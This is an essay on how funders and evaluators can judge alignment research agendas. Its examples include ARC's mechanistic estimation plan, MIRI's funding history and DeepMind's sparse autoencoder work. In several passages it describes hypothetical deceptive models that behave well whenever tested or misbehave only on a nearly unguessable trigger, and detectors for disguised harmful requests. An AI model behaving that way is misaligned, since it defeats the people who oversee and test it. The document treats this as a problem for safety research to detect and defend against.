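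### The Alignment Research Center's plan

ARC's agenda is a good case because its researchers have described the steps in unusual detail. Winer (2026) gives the most useful account in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Winer works at ARC but doesn't speak for the whole organisation.

In this plan, ARC's software would monitor a powerful model during training and detect structure as it forms in the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. The software would turn that structure into advice for an estimator, an algorithm that estimates the model's average behavior without relying on test runs. Given a description of the inputs the model will meet, the estimator would calculate the probability of something catastrophic, such as the model helping to stage a coup. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, which they could do even if they had never seen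 an input that made the model behave catastrophically.

ARC judges its estimators by a standard it calls the Matching Sampling Principle. The principle is a conjecture that some "mechanistic" estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. In ARC's main formal version, the estimator $G$ receives the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. It may take about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, and it must satisfy

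$$E_c\!\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\, E_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

$M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output, and the right-hand side is the squared error of sampling. The extra input $c$ works like a question about the network, chosen at random after someone has written the explanation. Without $c$, the explanation could contain the answer. A more practical version of the principle also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation during training, in about the time training takes.

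ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's informal rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose we have grounds to expect an average output of 0, then check a hundred of the $2^n$ possible inputs and get 1 each time. Our estimate should be $100/2^n$, whereas extrapolating from the sample would give 1. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse answer because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tests, and ARC wants a method that such a model can't fool.

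### What ARC can do so far

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives its main result for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Its method is easiest to see with one neuron. Suppose the neuron adds three times one input to four times another, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, the total is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The average output is therefore $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99, which can be calculated without running the neuron. An estimate from averaging a hundred random runs would typically be off by about 0.3.

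In later layers the signals are no longer exactly normal, and they depend on one another, so the algorithm summarizes their distribution with cumulants and passes these from layer to layer. Cumulants include the means, the covariances, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

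For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high precision, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly use the more common ReLU function from the example. At width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC says the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

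The results on rare events matter more for the safety plan. Using as much compute as it would take to draw 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would almost always produce no such event. An earlier attempt by ARC researchers, on small trained language models, did worse than importance sampling, a standard method that draws extra samples where the rare event is more likely. The new result is much better, but for an easier kind of network.

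Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees apply only while the weights are random.

ARC seems to have passed a hoop test, which should raise an evaluator's confidence in the plan only slightly. If the estimators had failed even on random networks, there would have been little reason to expect success on trained ones. But the method relies on randomness, so ARC might well have succeeded here even if the rest of the plan is hopeless. Suppose the chance of this result was 90% if the plan can work and 60% if it can't. Then the result raises a 5% chance of success to about 7%, whereas a clear failure would have cut it to about 1%.

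ARC has since extended the approach to other random problems in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. Winer says that ARC still learns something important from each new architecture. For an evaluator, though, another success on a random problem mostly repeats a test that ARC has already passed, and ten of them would be much weaker evidence than one success on a trained network.

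### The missing ingredients

Winer lists five ingredients that the plan needs, one of them optional.

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 | What a lack of results would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators that don't rely on sampling | Strong results on random networks | Already passed an early hoop test |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial case fully understood | Serious, because ARC has worked on this for years and the plan depends on it |
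| A way to handle real-world inputs | Simple cases look solvable | Little so far, because ARC has hardly worked on it |
| A mathematical definition of what to reward | Very little recent work | Almost nothing for several years |
| Detecting good results that come about for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture | Little, because the work is mostly on hold |

ARC hasn't yet done much of the work on real-world inputs or on what to reward, so by Weiss's distinction the lack of results isn't evidence that the ideas are wrong. It is still a reason for caution about the plan as a whole. Winer calls the definition of what to reward the most neglected part of the agenda and says ARC won't be able to test techniques for it for years.

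ARC has at least a sketch of an answer for real-world inputs. Nobody can deduce how often people will ask a chatbot for homework help, so ARC would learn the pattern of inputs from samples and then analyse the model mechanistically. Winer thinks learning from samples is safe here because, unless someone has tampered with the data, nothing has shaped the world to fool people in the way that training may have shaped the model.

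ARC's work rests on the no-coincidence principle, the belief that whenever a network does something a random network would be very unlikely to do, there is a reason someone could write down. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. ARC wants to watch training because studying only the finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs, and a network's weights might be scrambled the same way.

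In November 2025, ARC reported substantial partial progress on the narrow case of a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer and only the second layer trained. Seven months later, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using structure. He said good toy examples would be a big success and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

That warning is close to a hoop test, but "continued" sets no deadline and people could disagree about what counts as a "toy example". A sharper version might use several small networks trained on tasks with exactly defined inputs. ARC would get the full record of training, and about as much computing power to find explanations as training used. ARC would fail the test if its estimators couldn't match sampling on these networks by an agreed date.

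Suppose an evaluator starts from Christiano's 10% for the whole plan, and thinks ARC has a 90% chance of passing within a year if the plan can work and a 30% chance if it can't. Failure would lower the 10% to under 2%, and success would raise it to 25%. But if a workable plan had only a 50% chance of passing in a year, failure would lower the 10% to about 7%. The same failure could count heavily against the plan or only slightly, so it matters that ARC and the evaluator agree on the chance of passing before the year begins.

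### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he puts the chance that the full plan works at about 0% and says his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. ARC supported him in writing about the problems and, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

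Matolcsi worried most that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. If someone types "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama" because that is what followed in the training data. An explanation has to accept this as a brute fact. But if it can also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely when people ask it to, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could separate the brute facts an explanation should accept from those it shouldn't.

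He also worried about how an algorithm would decide what to explain. A model might represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity causes both. An algorithm that rewards deeper explanations could use up its resources on rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model where deception is hidden.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC now accepts unexplained facts only about the outside world, and aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. Its method should be able to predict from a chess-playing network's weights how much losing the queen lowers the network's chance of winning, more accurately than someone could by playing out a batch of games. The plan no longer requires choosing which questions deserve attention, because ARC hopes to learn a single explanation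 that can answer typical questions about the whole network. The estimator can handle unimportant details by calculating for longer.

When a team revises its theory after criticism, an evaluator should check whether the new version is easier or harder to test. ARC's revision looks easier to test, because if ARC fails to explain a small network that plays chess, its researchers can no longer call the network's behaviour a brute fact, a limit acknowledged in the reply. The revision also makes the plan more ambitious and moves the difficulty into the step where ARC has no complete results.

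Some of Matolcsi's other concerns remain. A company might refuse to retrain its model from scratch, and then ARC couldn't watch all of its training. A deceptive model might also misbehave only when it sees a signal that is almost impossible to guess, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Even a very good estimate of its chance of misbehaving on the inputs ARC considers would then be too close to zero for training against it to achieve anything. ARC accepts that it would need more sophisticated methods for this.

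Matolcsi put the probability at "about 0%" but was unusually clear about what would change his mind. He said he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, and would consider it close to a smoking gun. If ARC explained networks doing only one such task, like finding the second-largest number in a list, he would still be impressed but would want to look at the details before updating much. An evaluator could ask critics and supporters of any agenda which results would change their minds. A result that both sides name is probably a good test.

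Matolcsi also thinks that if the plan fails, people should judge ARC's work by the same standards as other interpretability research, because he thinks it has a decent chance of producing a useful technique along the way. An evaluator who scored ARC only on the full plan would miss that value.

### Does good research need a theory of change?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected to this way of judging research in response to an interpretability team's decision to choose projects by their likely practical effect. He argued that important scientific work often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the biggest breakthroughs in advance. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had worked out the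 theories. He thinks they might never have worked them out if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years.

If Ngo is right, the lack of a theory of change is at most weak evidence against a fundamental research agenda, and an evaluator should put more weight on whether the researchers are gaining new understanding. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. To know whether curiosity is a good guide, an evaluator would also need to count the curious people whose work led nowhere.

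Researchers can also set hoop tests for a theory without knowing how it will be useful. Darwin wrote that his theory would break down if anyone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many slight changes. An agent foundations researcher who can't say how a theory of goals would make AI safer might still be able to say what would show that the theory is wrong. If they can't do that either, a lack of results will never be strong evidence against the theory, and the evaluator can only limit the budget.

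Ngo complained that much of the field no longer even aspires to solve alignment. One commenter replied that many researchers do expect smaller improvements to reduce the risk substantially, and that since the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, anyone who thinks such work can succeed should generally favour it. Another observed that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger, and that researchers who follow it without thinking about strategy can do harm.

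An evaluator who accepts the case for incremental work can reasonably ask for regular results, and move money when the results stop, if present methods can be extended to much more capable systems. If they can't be extended, a long series of small successes would be poor evidence of safety. Evaluators can't determine which is true of alignment from how common incremental progress is in general.

ARC's own history gives some support to both sides. It introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 as part of broad, fundamental research into formalising heuristic reasoning, and only later adopted the measurable goal of beating sampling. But ARC says it discovered the details that made the algorithm accurate only because it had that goal. When Wu and colleagues removed two of those details, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

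## How long do successful research programmes go without visible results?

ARC took about four years to get from its first work on cumulant propagation to its results on random networks. To judge whether that is slow, an evaluator needs to know how long successful research in other fields has gone without visible results, and medicine has some of the best records of this.

MIT Technology Review's *Hard Road for Medical Treatments* (2008) describes a study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues of 32 treatments, each the subject of a promising paper from 1990 to 2004 with more than 1,000 citations. They traced each treatment back to the first publication or patent that described it. According to a passage quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, the median gap between that description and the first highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half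 of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years.

Those 24 years are a poor guide to how long to wait for a research team. They are counted from when someone first made or isolated the substance, and perhaps nobody studied it as a treatment for much of that time. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s claimed that it greatly improved survival. Longer delays were also, if anything, associated with claims that held up less well. Later research contradicted or weakened the claims for 13 of the 32 treatments, and their median gap was 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest.

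People also often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three gave 17 years, but measured different things. One covered the time from original research to use by doctors, another followed four generations of papers on the care of newborn babies, and the third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures agree partly because longer delays are hard to trace.

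The usual source for the 17-year figure is a 2000 article by Balas and Boren. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, point out that the article's own calculation gave 15.6 years from a landmark study until doctors used the findings half the time. For 9.3 of those years, the findings were already in reviews and textbooks. That part of the delay shows how slowly doctors change their habits and has little to do with whether the research was succeeding.

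Newer estimates vary too. *So what?*, a review of implementation science, cites an average of 15 years from publication to use for five cancer-control practices, including mammography. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* found that cancer treatments took an average of about nine years to go from a first human trial to a recommendation in German guidelines.

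For an evaluator, the time until a successful programme shows its first informative result matters more than the time until patients benefit. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) reports both times for seven medical advances, measured from when someone had defined a clear intervention and chosen it for testing.

| Intervention | Years to first human research | Years to widespread use in the UK |
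|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug | 3 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 4 | 20 |
| Screening for swelling of the main artery in the abdomen | 0 | 26 |
| Smoking bans (from the first evidence on passive smoking) | 14 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 48 |
| Early treatment services for schizophrenia | 6 | 18 |

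Both drugs were in human trials within four years, and amlodipine was in a large late-stage trial within six. A funder who had heard nothing about either drug after ten years would have had good reason to worry, even though widespread use was still at least ten years away. The two psychological therapies would have looked much less promising at that point. Some of these dates are estimates, and Hanney and colleagues admit that any starting point is somewhat arbitrary.

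### Papers that nobody cited for decades

A sleeping beauty is a paper that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. They gave each paper a "beauty coefficient",

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)},$$

where $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication and $t_m$ is the year with the most. The line $\ell_t$ gives the citations the paper would have had if they had risen steadily from the first year to the peak. Suppose a paper has no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten. The line rises by two a year, so $B = 0 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 18 = 90$. A paper whose citations really did rise by two a year would score zero.

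A 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces has the highest score for delayed recognition, 11,600. Its citations began rising sharply in 2002. Citations of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics did so in 1994. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between such "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional.

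Long neglect followed by success is rare by most standards. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, checked 450,000 papers from 1980 and found only 60 that had few citations for five years and then became highly cited over the next fifteen. van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, used a looser standard. Of medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year for five years, about one in 800 averaged at least five a year over the next five. In the latest period for which they could compare the two, papers that became well cited after ten years of few citations were about one-eighth as common as those that did so after five.

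Luck may account for some of these cases. *A mathematical theory of citing* produces sleeping beauties in a simulation where scientists choose their citations at random. Chance explains the extreme cases less convincingly. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations between physics papers, no paper scored above 30 on their measure of delayed recognition, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722.

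A sleeping beauty, a paper that goes largely uncited for years before it is cited heavily, already has results when it is published. In 1958 Hummers and Offeman published a method for making graphite oxide. Citations took off in 2007, but any chemist could have tried the recipe in 1958 and seen whether it worked. Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so many probably got little attention until someone in another field needed them. An alignment team can therefore reasonably say that a lack of citations shows little about the quality of its work, but it can't use these papers to excuse having produced nothing that others could cite.

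### Neural networks and the benchmarks of the 1990s

Neural networks are a more worrying case, because researchers did test them and preferred something else. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s. Many researchers switched to these machines, which sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, came out in 1997 and gathered citations slowly for a decade before companies used it in voice assistants. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors won so clearly on ImageNet, a large image recognition benchmark, that the field switched back.

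Lotfi and colleagues call the earlier switch "locally rational but ultimately misleading". The benchmarks may have correctly shown which method was better with the data and computers of the time, but it was a mistake to treat that result as a forecast. An evaluator in 1998 might have done better to ask how much each method would improve with far more data and computing power, although few people could have known how much of either was coming.

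Lotfi and colleagues use a term from biology, exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another. For example, some jaw bones of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find unexpected uses, but only if someone keeps working on them until then. The paper argues that a field organised around benchmarks makes this less likely. A new approach has to compete against methods that researchers have spent years tuning, so it tends to lose at first and then struggles to attract papers, money and students.

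They think the problem is worse for alignment. There is a correct answer to whether a photograph contains a bird, and decades of experience have shown that better scores on such questions usually meant real progress. Scores on alignment or interpretability have no comparable record, and people don't agree on what those words require. A field that selects ideas by these scores could discard ideas it will need.

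Their remedies would keep benchmarks but reduce their influence. Conferences could score papers under several systems, perhaps one that rewards novelty and another that rewards benchmark results, and accept the best from each. They could choose by lottery among papers of nearly equal quality, so that the same reviewing habits don't decide every close case. Strong disagreement between reviewers would be a reason to take an idea seriously. Exploratory work would also get its own venues and long-term funding.

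### The failures that nobody counts

Almost all the examples in this argument are ideas that eventually succeeded, so they don't show a funder how likely an ignored idea is to succeed. A supporter of a struggling agenda can truthfully say that people once ignored neural networks too, but that only helps estimate how often successful ideas were ignored at first. By van Raan and Winnink's count, for every medical paper that took off after five quiet years, around 800 did not.

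Most of those papers never promised much, so they are a harsh comparison for an ambitious agenda. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) offers a fairer one. It selected 101 articles published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and followed all of them, including the failures, to October 2002.

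| Stage reached by 2002 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Promising article | 101 |
| Randomised trial | 27 |
| Randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed treatment | 5 |
| Extensive use | 1 |

Someone who backed one of these findings at random had about a 5% chance of seeing a licensed treatment within roughly twenty years. If all five licensed treatments had a favourable trial first, as seems likely, then about 26% of the findings with a favourable trial led to a licensed treatment, and none of the others did.

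In the same study, findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later. Funding may partly explain this. Findings with an author from industry moved into human research about eight times as fast, so some of the others may have been sound ideas that lacked a sponsor.

Studies that start from successes can't provide figures like these. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) plan to measure the delay again using 159 trials of anaemia drugs for kidney patients. They chose trials that had already reached a guideline, which they acknowledge is not typical.

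Lotfi and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the innovations that benchmarks prevented. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. This is a fair argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two neglected agendas. They also concede that they can't tell sleeping beauties from work that deserves its neglect, so they propose supporting such work for a limited time and then checking how it turned out. A limit of five or even ten years from the LSTM's publication would have expired before neural networks won on ImageNet.

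### Were the winners really silent?

Many successful research programmes produced results that specialists could recognise well before their wider success. In 1998, while support vector machines were gaining ground, Yann LeCun and colleagues described a neural network system that was already reading several million bank cheques a day. Neural networks had fallen in benchmark rankings, but a specialist could have seen that they worked on a hard practical problem. Lotfi and colleagues also cite Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, which was not used in general relativity until about sixty years after he developed it, though mathematicians could check the work and build on it throughout.

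Sleeping beauties also sometimes give small early signs. Van Raan and Winnink found that, on average, these papers gained citations slowly before the sudden rise. This probably wouldn't have helped anyone pick them out, because ordinary papers also gain citations in their first few years. Patent citations may be more useful. A growing share of medical sleeping beauties were cited in a patent before other scientists took notice, so an inventor had already found a use for the work.

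These examples suggest asking specialists what an agenda has achieved by its own standards, even when it looks weak by other people's standards. But specialists often support the agenda they are judging, and failed programmes can also produce small encouraging signs.

### Does the programme predict anything new?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a research programme while it is still under way. In his account, a programme has a hard core of ideas that its researchers refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions that they normally change when something goes wrong. The programme makes theoretical progress if these changes lead it to predict facts that nobody expected, and empirical progress if observations confirm some of those predictions. It is degenerating if its researchers only adjust their assumptions to fit failures that have already happened.

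In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which told them where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same idea and looked for a planet called Vulcan. They never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity. Both assumptions were reasonable and led to new predictions, but only the one about Uranus was confirmed.

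By this standard, ARC's revised plan counts as theoretical progress because it predicts that ARC's method can explain a chess-playing network. It will count as empirical progress only if ARC explains one.

Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, and he accepted that one could recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that this makes the standard useless as advice. If researchers may wait for a recovery, they can always wait a little longer, but a fixed time limit would end some programmes just before they recovered. Both dangers are real, since astronomers searched too long for Vulcan and a time limit could have ended research on neural networks before it recovered.

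Part of Lakatos's reply was that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admitted its poor record, but that funders could just as rationally refuse to pay for it.

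## What happened when alignment agendas were judged by early results?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose research progress it could hardly measure. MIRI had moved to full-time technical research in 2013, most of it on agent foundations, the theoretical study of very capable AI systems. The problems it studied included how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and how it could reason reliably about computations like its own.

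### A funder reviews agent foundations

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Two technical advisers reviewed each of the four that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

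Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. Most reviewers found the results nontrivial but unimpressive, although one thought a paper on self-reference in proof-checking software was impressive technical work. The advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, but decided to give $500,000 instead.

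The lukewarm reviews were probably weak evidence. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Suppose the chance of a lukewarm review was 85% if MIRI had made real progress and 95% if it hadn't. A lukewarm review would then lower the odds of real progress by only about a tenth. Any struggling team could offer this excuse, but it is more credible when offered before the reviews are in. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge the work, and it gave the $500,000 partly because its assessment might be wrong and other funders were unlikely to step in.

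The fifth result was logical induction, a method for reasoning about unproved mathematical statements. It got no outside review in 2016 because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. A year later, a respected machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another grant of $2.65 million over two years.

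One enthusiastic review can look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a reviewer has a 15% chance of being enthusiastic about valuable work and a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about work with little value. On its own, an enthusiastic review triples the odds that the work is valuable. But if ten people review the work, the chance that exactly one is enthusiastic is 35% if it is valuable and 32% if it isn't, so that result is almost no evidence either way. Open Philanthropy gave this reviewer extra weight for having a rare combination of expertise and interest. That seems reasonable if most of the others couldn't have recognised good work, though it is safer to decide whose opinion should count before reading the reviews.

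The advisers' judgement about timing has held up better than the reviews of individual papers. They strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. They could have reached this conclusion however good the papers were. Ten years later, the strongest AI systems are all built with deep learning.

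### MIRI gives up on its own new directions

In 2017 MIRI began a second, more engineering-heavy programme to find a new foundation for AI that people could understand from the start, instead of gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment that trains neural networks. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes researchers building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions. MIRI kept the technical details private.

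MIRI judged the work by "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Its example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians in 1700 but students can now learn to reason about correctly. MIRI acknowledged that, for now, people would have to recognise such progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. Its researchers were encouraged that their work kept opening up exciting new lines of inquiry, and none of them expected it "to die soon".

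Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The excitement in 2018 had evidently been a poor indicator, since new questions can keep appearing in a drifting programme as well as in a sound one.

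Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory. They stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly to be ready before AI became as capable as people.

An idea can therefore become a worse bet without becoming less likely to be true. Let $q$ be the probability that the idea is sound, $m$ the average number of years a sound idea needs, and $D$ the number of years available. With the constant-rate model used earlier for waiting times, the chance of success in time is

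$$q\left(1 - e^{-D/m}\right).$$

If $q = 0.3$, $m = 10$ and $D = 15$, the chance is about 0.23. Suppose slow progress then raises $m$ to 30, and advances elsewhere in AI cut $D$ to 10. The chance falls to 0.085, even though the researchers are as confident in the idea as before. Someone with a longer deadline could reasonably take up the same idea.

MIRI kept supporting some agent foundations work, but in 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI (2024) explains that it had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings about AI than it expected. In a poll of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed with the new priorities and argued that MIRI was better placed to contribute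 through research, including technical work to support regulation.

A reader replied that the record was too thin to justify such pessimism. By the reader's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the whole problem, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists also looked stuck while they all believed in an ether that carried light. When so few people have searched, and in similar places, their failure to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists. This is a good argument against concluding that theory can't solve alignment. It is less persuasive about timing, because a field of 20 people will probably be slow even if its ideas are good.

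### Sparse autoencoders and the wrong score

Mechanistic interpretability had the opposite problem for a while, with plenty of early results that were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons were the wrong unit for understanding a network, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several neurons.

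A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns a list of neuron activations $x$ into a much longer list $f$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what it learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

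$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Suppose a cat produces activations of (2, 1) on two neurons and a car produces (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both pictures, but an autoencoder can learn one entry, or "latent", for each pattern. Researchers hoped that each latent in a large language model would stand for a single concept.

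Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. According to a Google DeepMind progress update, the team's two main goals were scaling autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic research on them. The team mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of active latents. By this measure the work was going well. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported a design with a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than the usual design.

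Even then, some researchers doubted that the scores meant much. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction typically made a language model perform as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual way of reporting results made this loss look small. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 with the layer's output deleted. A researcher could report that the autoencoder recovers 98% of the performance, although that increase in error might undo years of progress in language models. Neel Nanda, who led DeepMind's team, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

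In 2025 the team tried a different kind of test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were going to be useful for ambitious goals. In the terms used earlier, they thought $s$, the chance that a working method produces an early result, was high. They tested the autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. They expected a detector that used only a few meaningful latents to handle new tricks better, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

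Smith and colleagues compared the detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the new tricks. A detector with one latent couldn't fit even the training examples. One with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, so the autoencoder seemed to be losing information that mattered.

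Other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce training data. The researchers' summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that the autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods and that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data with known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

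Smith and colleagues counted four kinds of disappointing result: two from probing, one from steering a model's behaviour and one from removing its knowledge. They didn't think any single failure was decisive. Suppose a method that was a big step forward would succeed in each such test 60% of the time, and a minor one 30%. Four failures then multiply the odds that the method is a big step rather than a minor one by $(0.4/0.7)^4$, or about 0.11. The odds should actually fall by less than this, because the tests used similar autoencoders and some other studies had found successes, mostly in narrow settings.

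### DeepMind changes course

The team stopped prioritizing autoencoder research in early 2025, and in December it announced a broader change. It would work on problems that mattered for safety rather than aim for a complete account of how a network works. It would test any method, however simple, on a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. It also recommended short time limits for exploratory work. Looking back, the team thought it had learned very little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could deliver what it hoped for, because it had been improving a score with no clear link to that goal.

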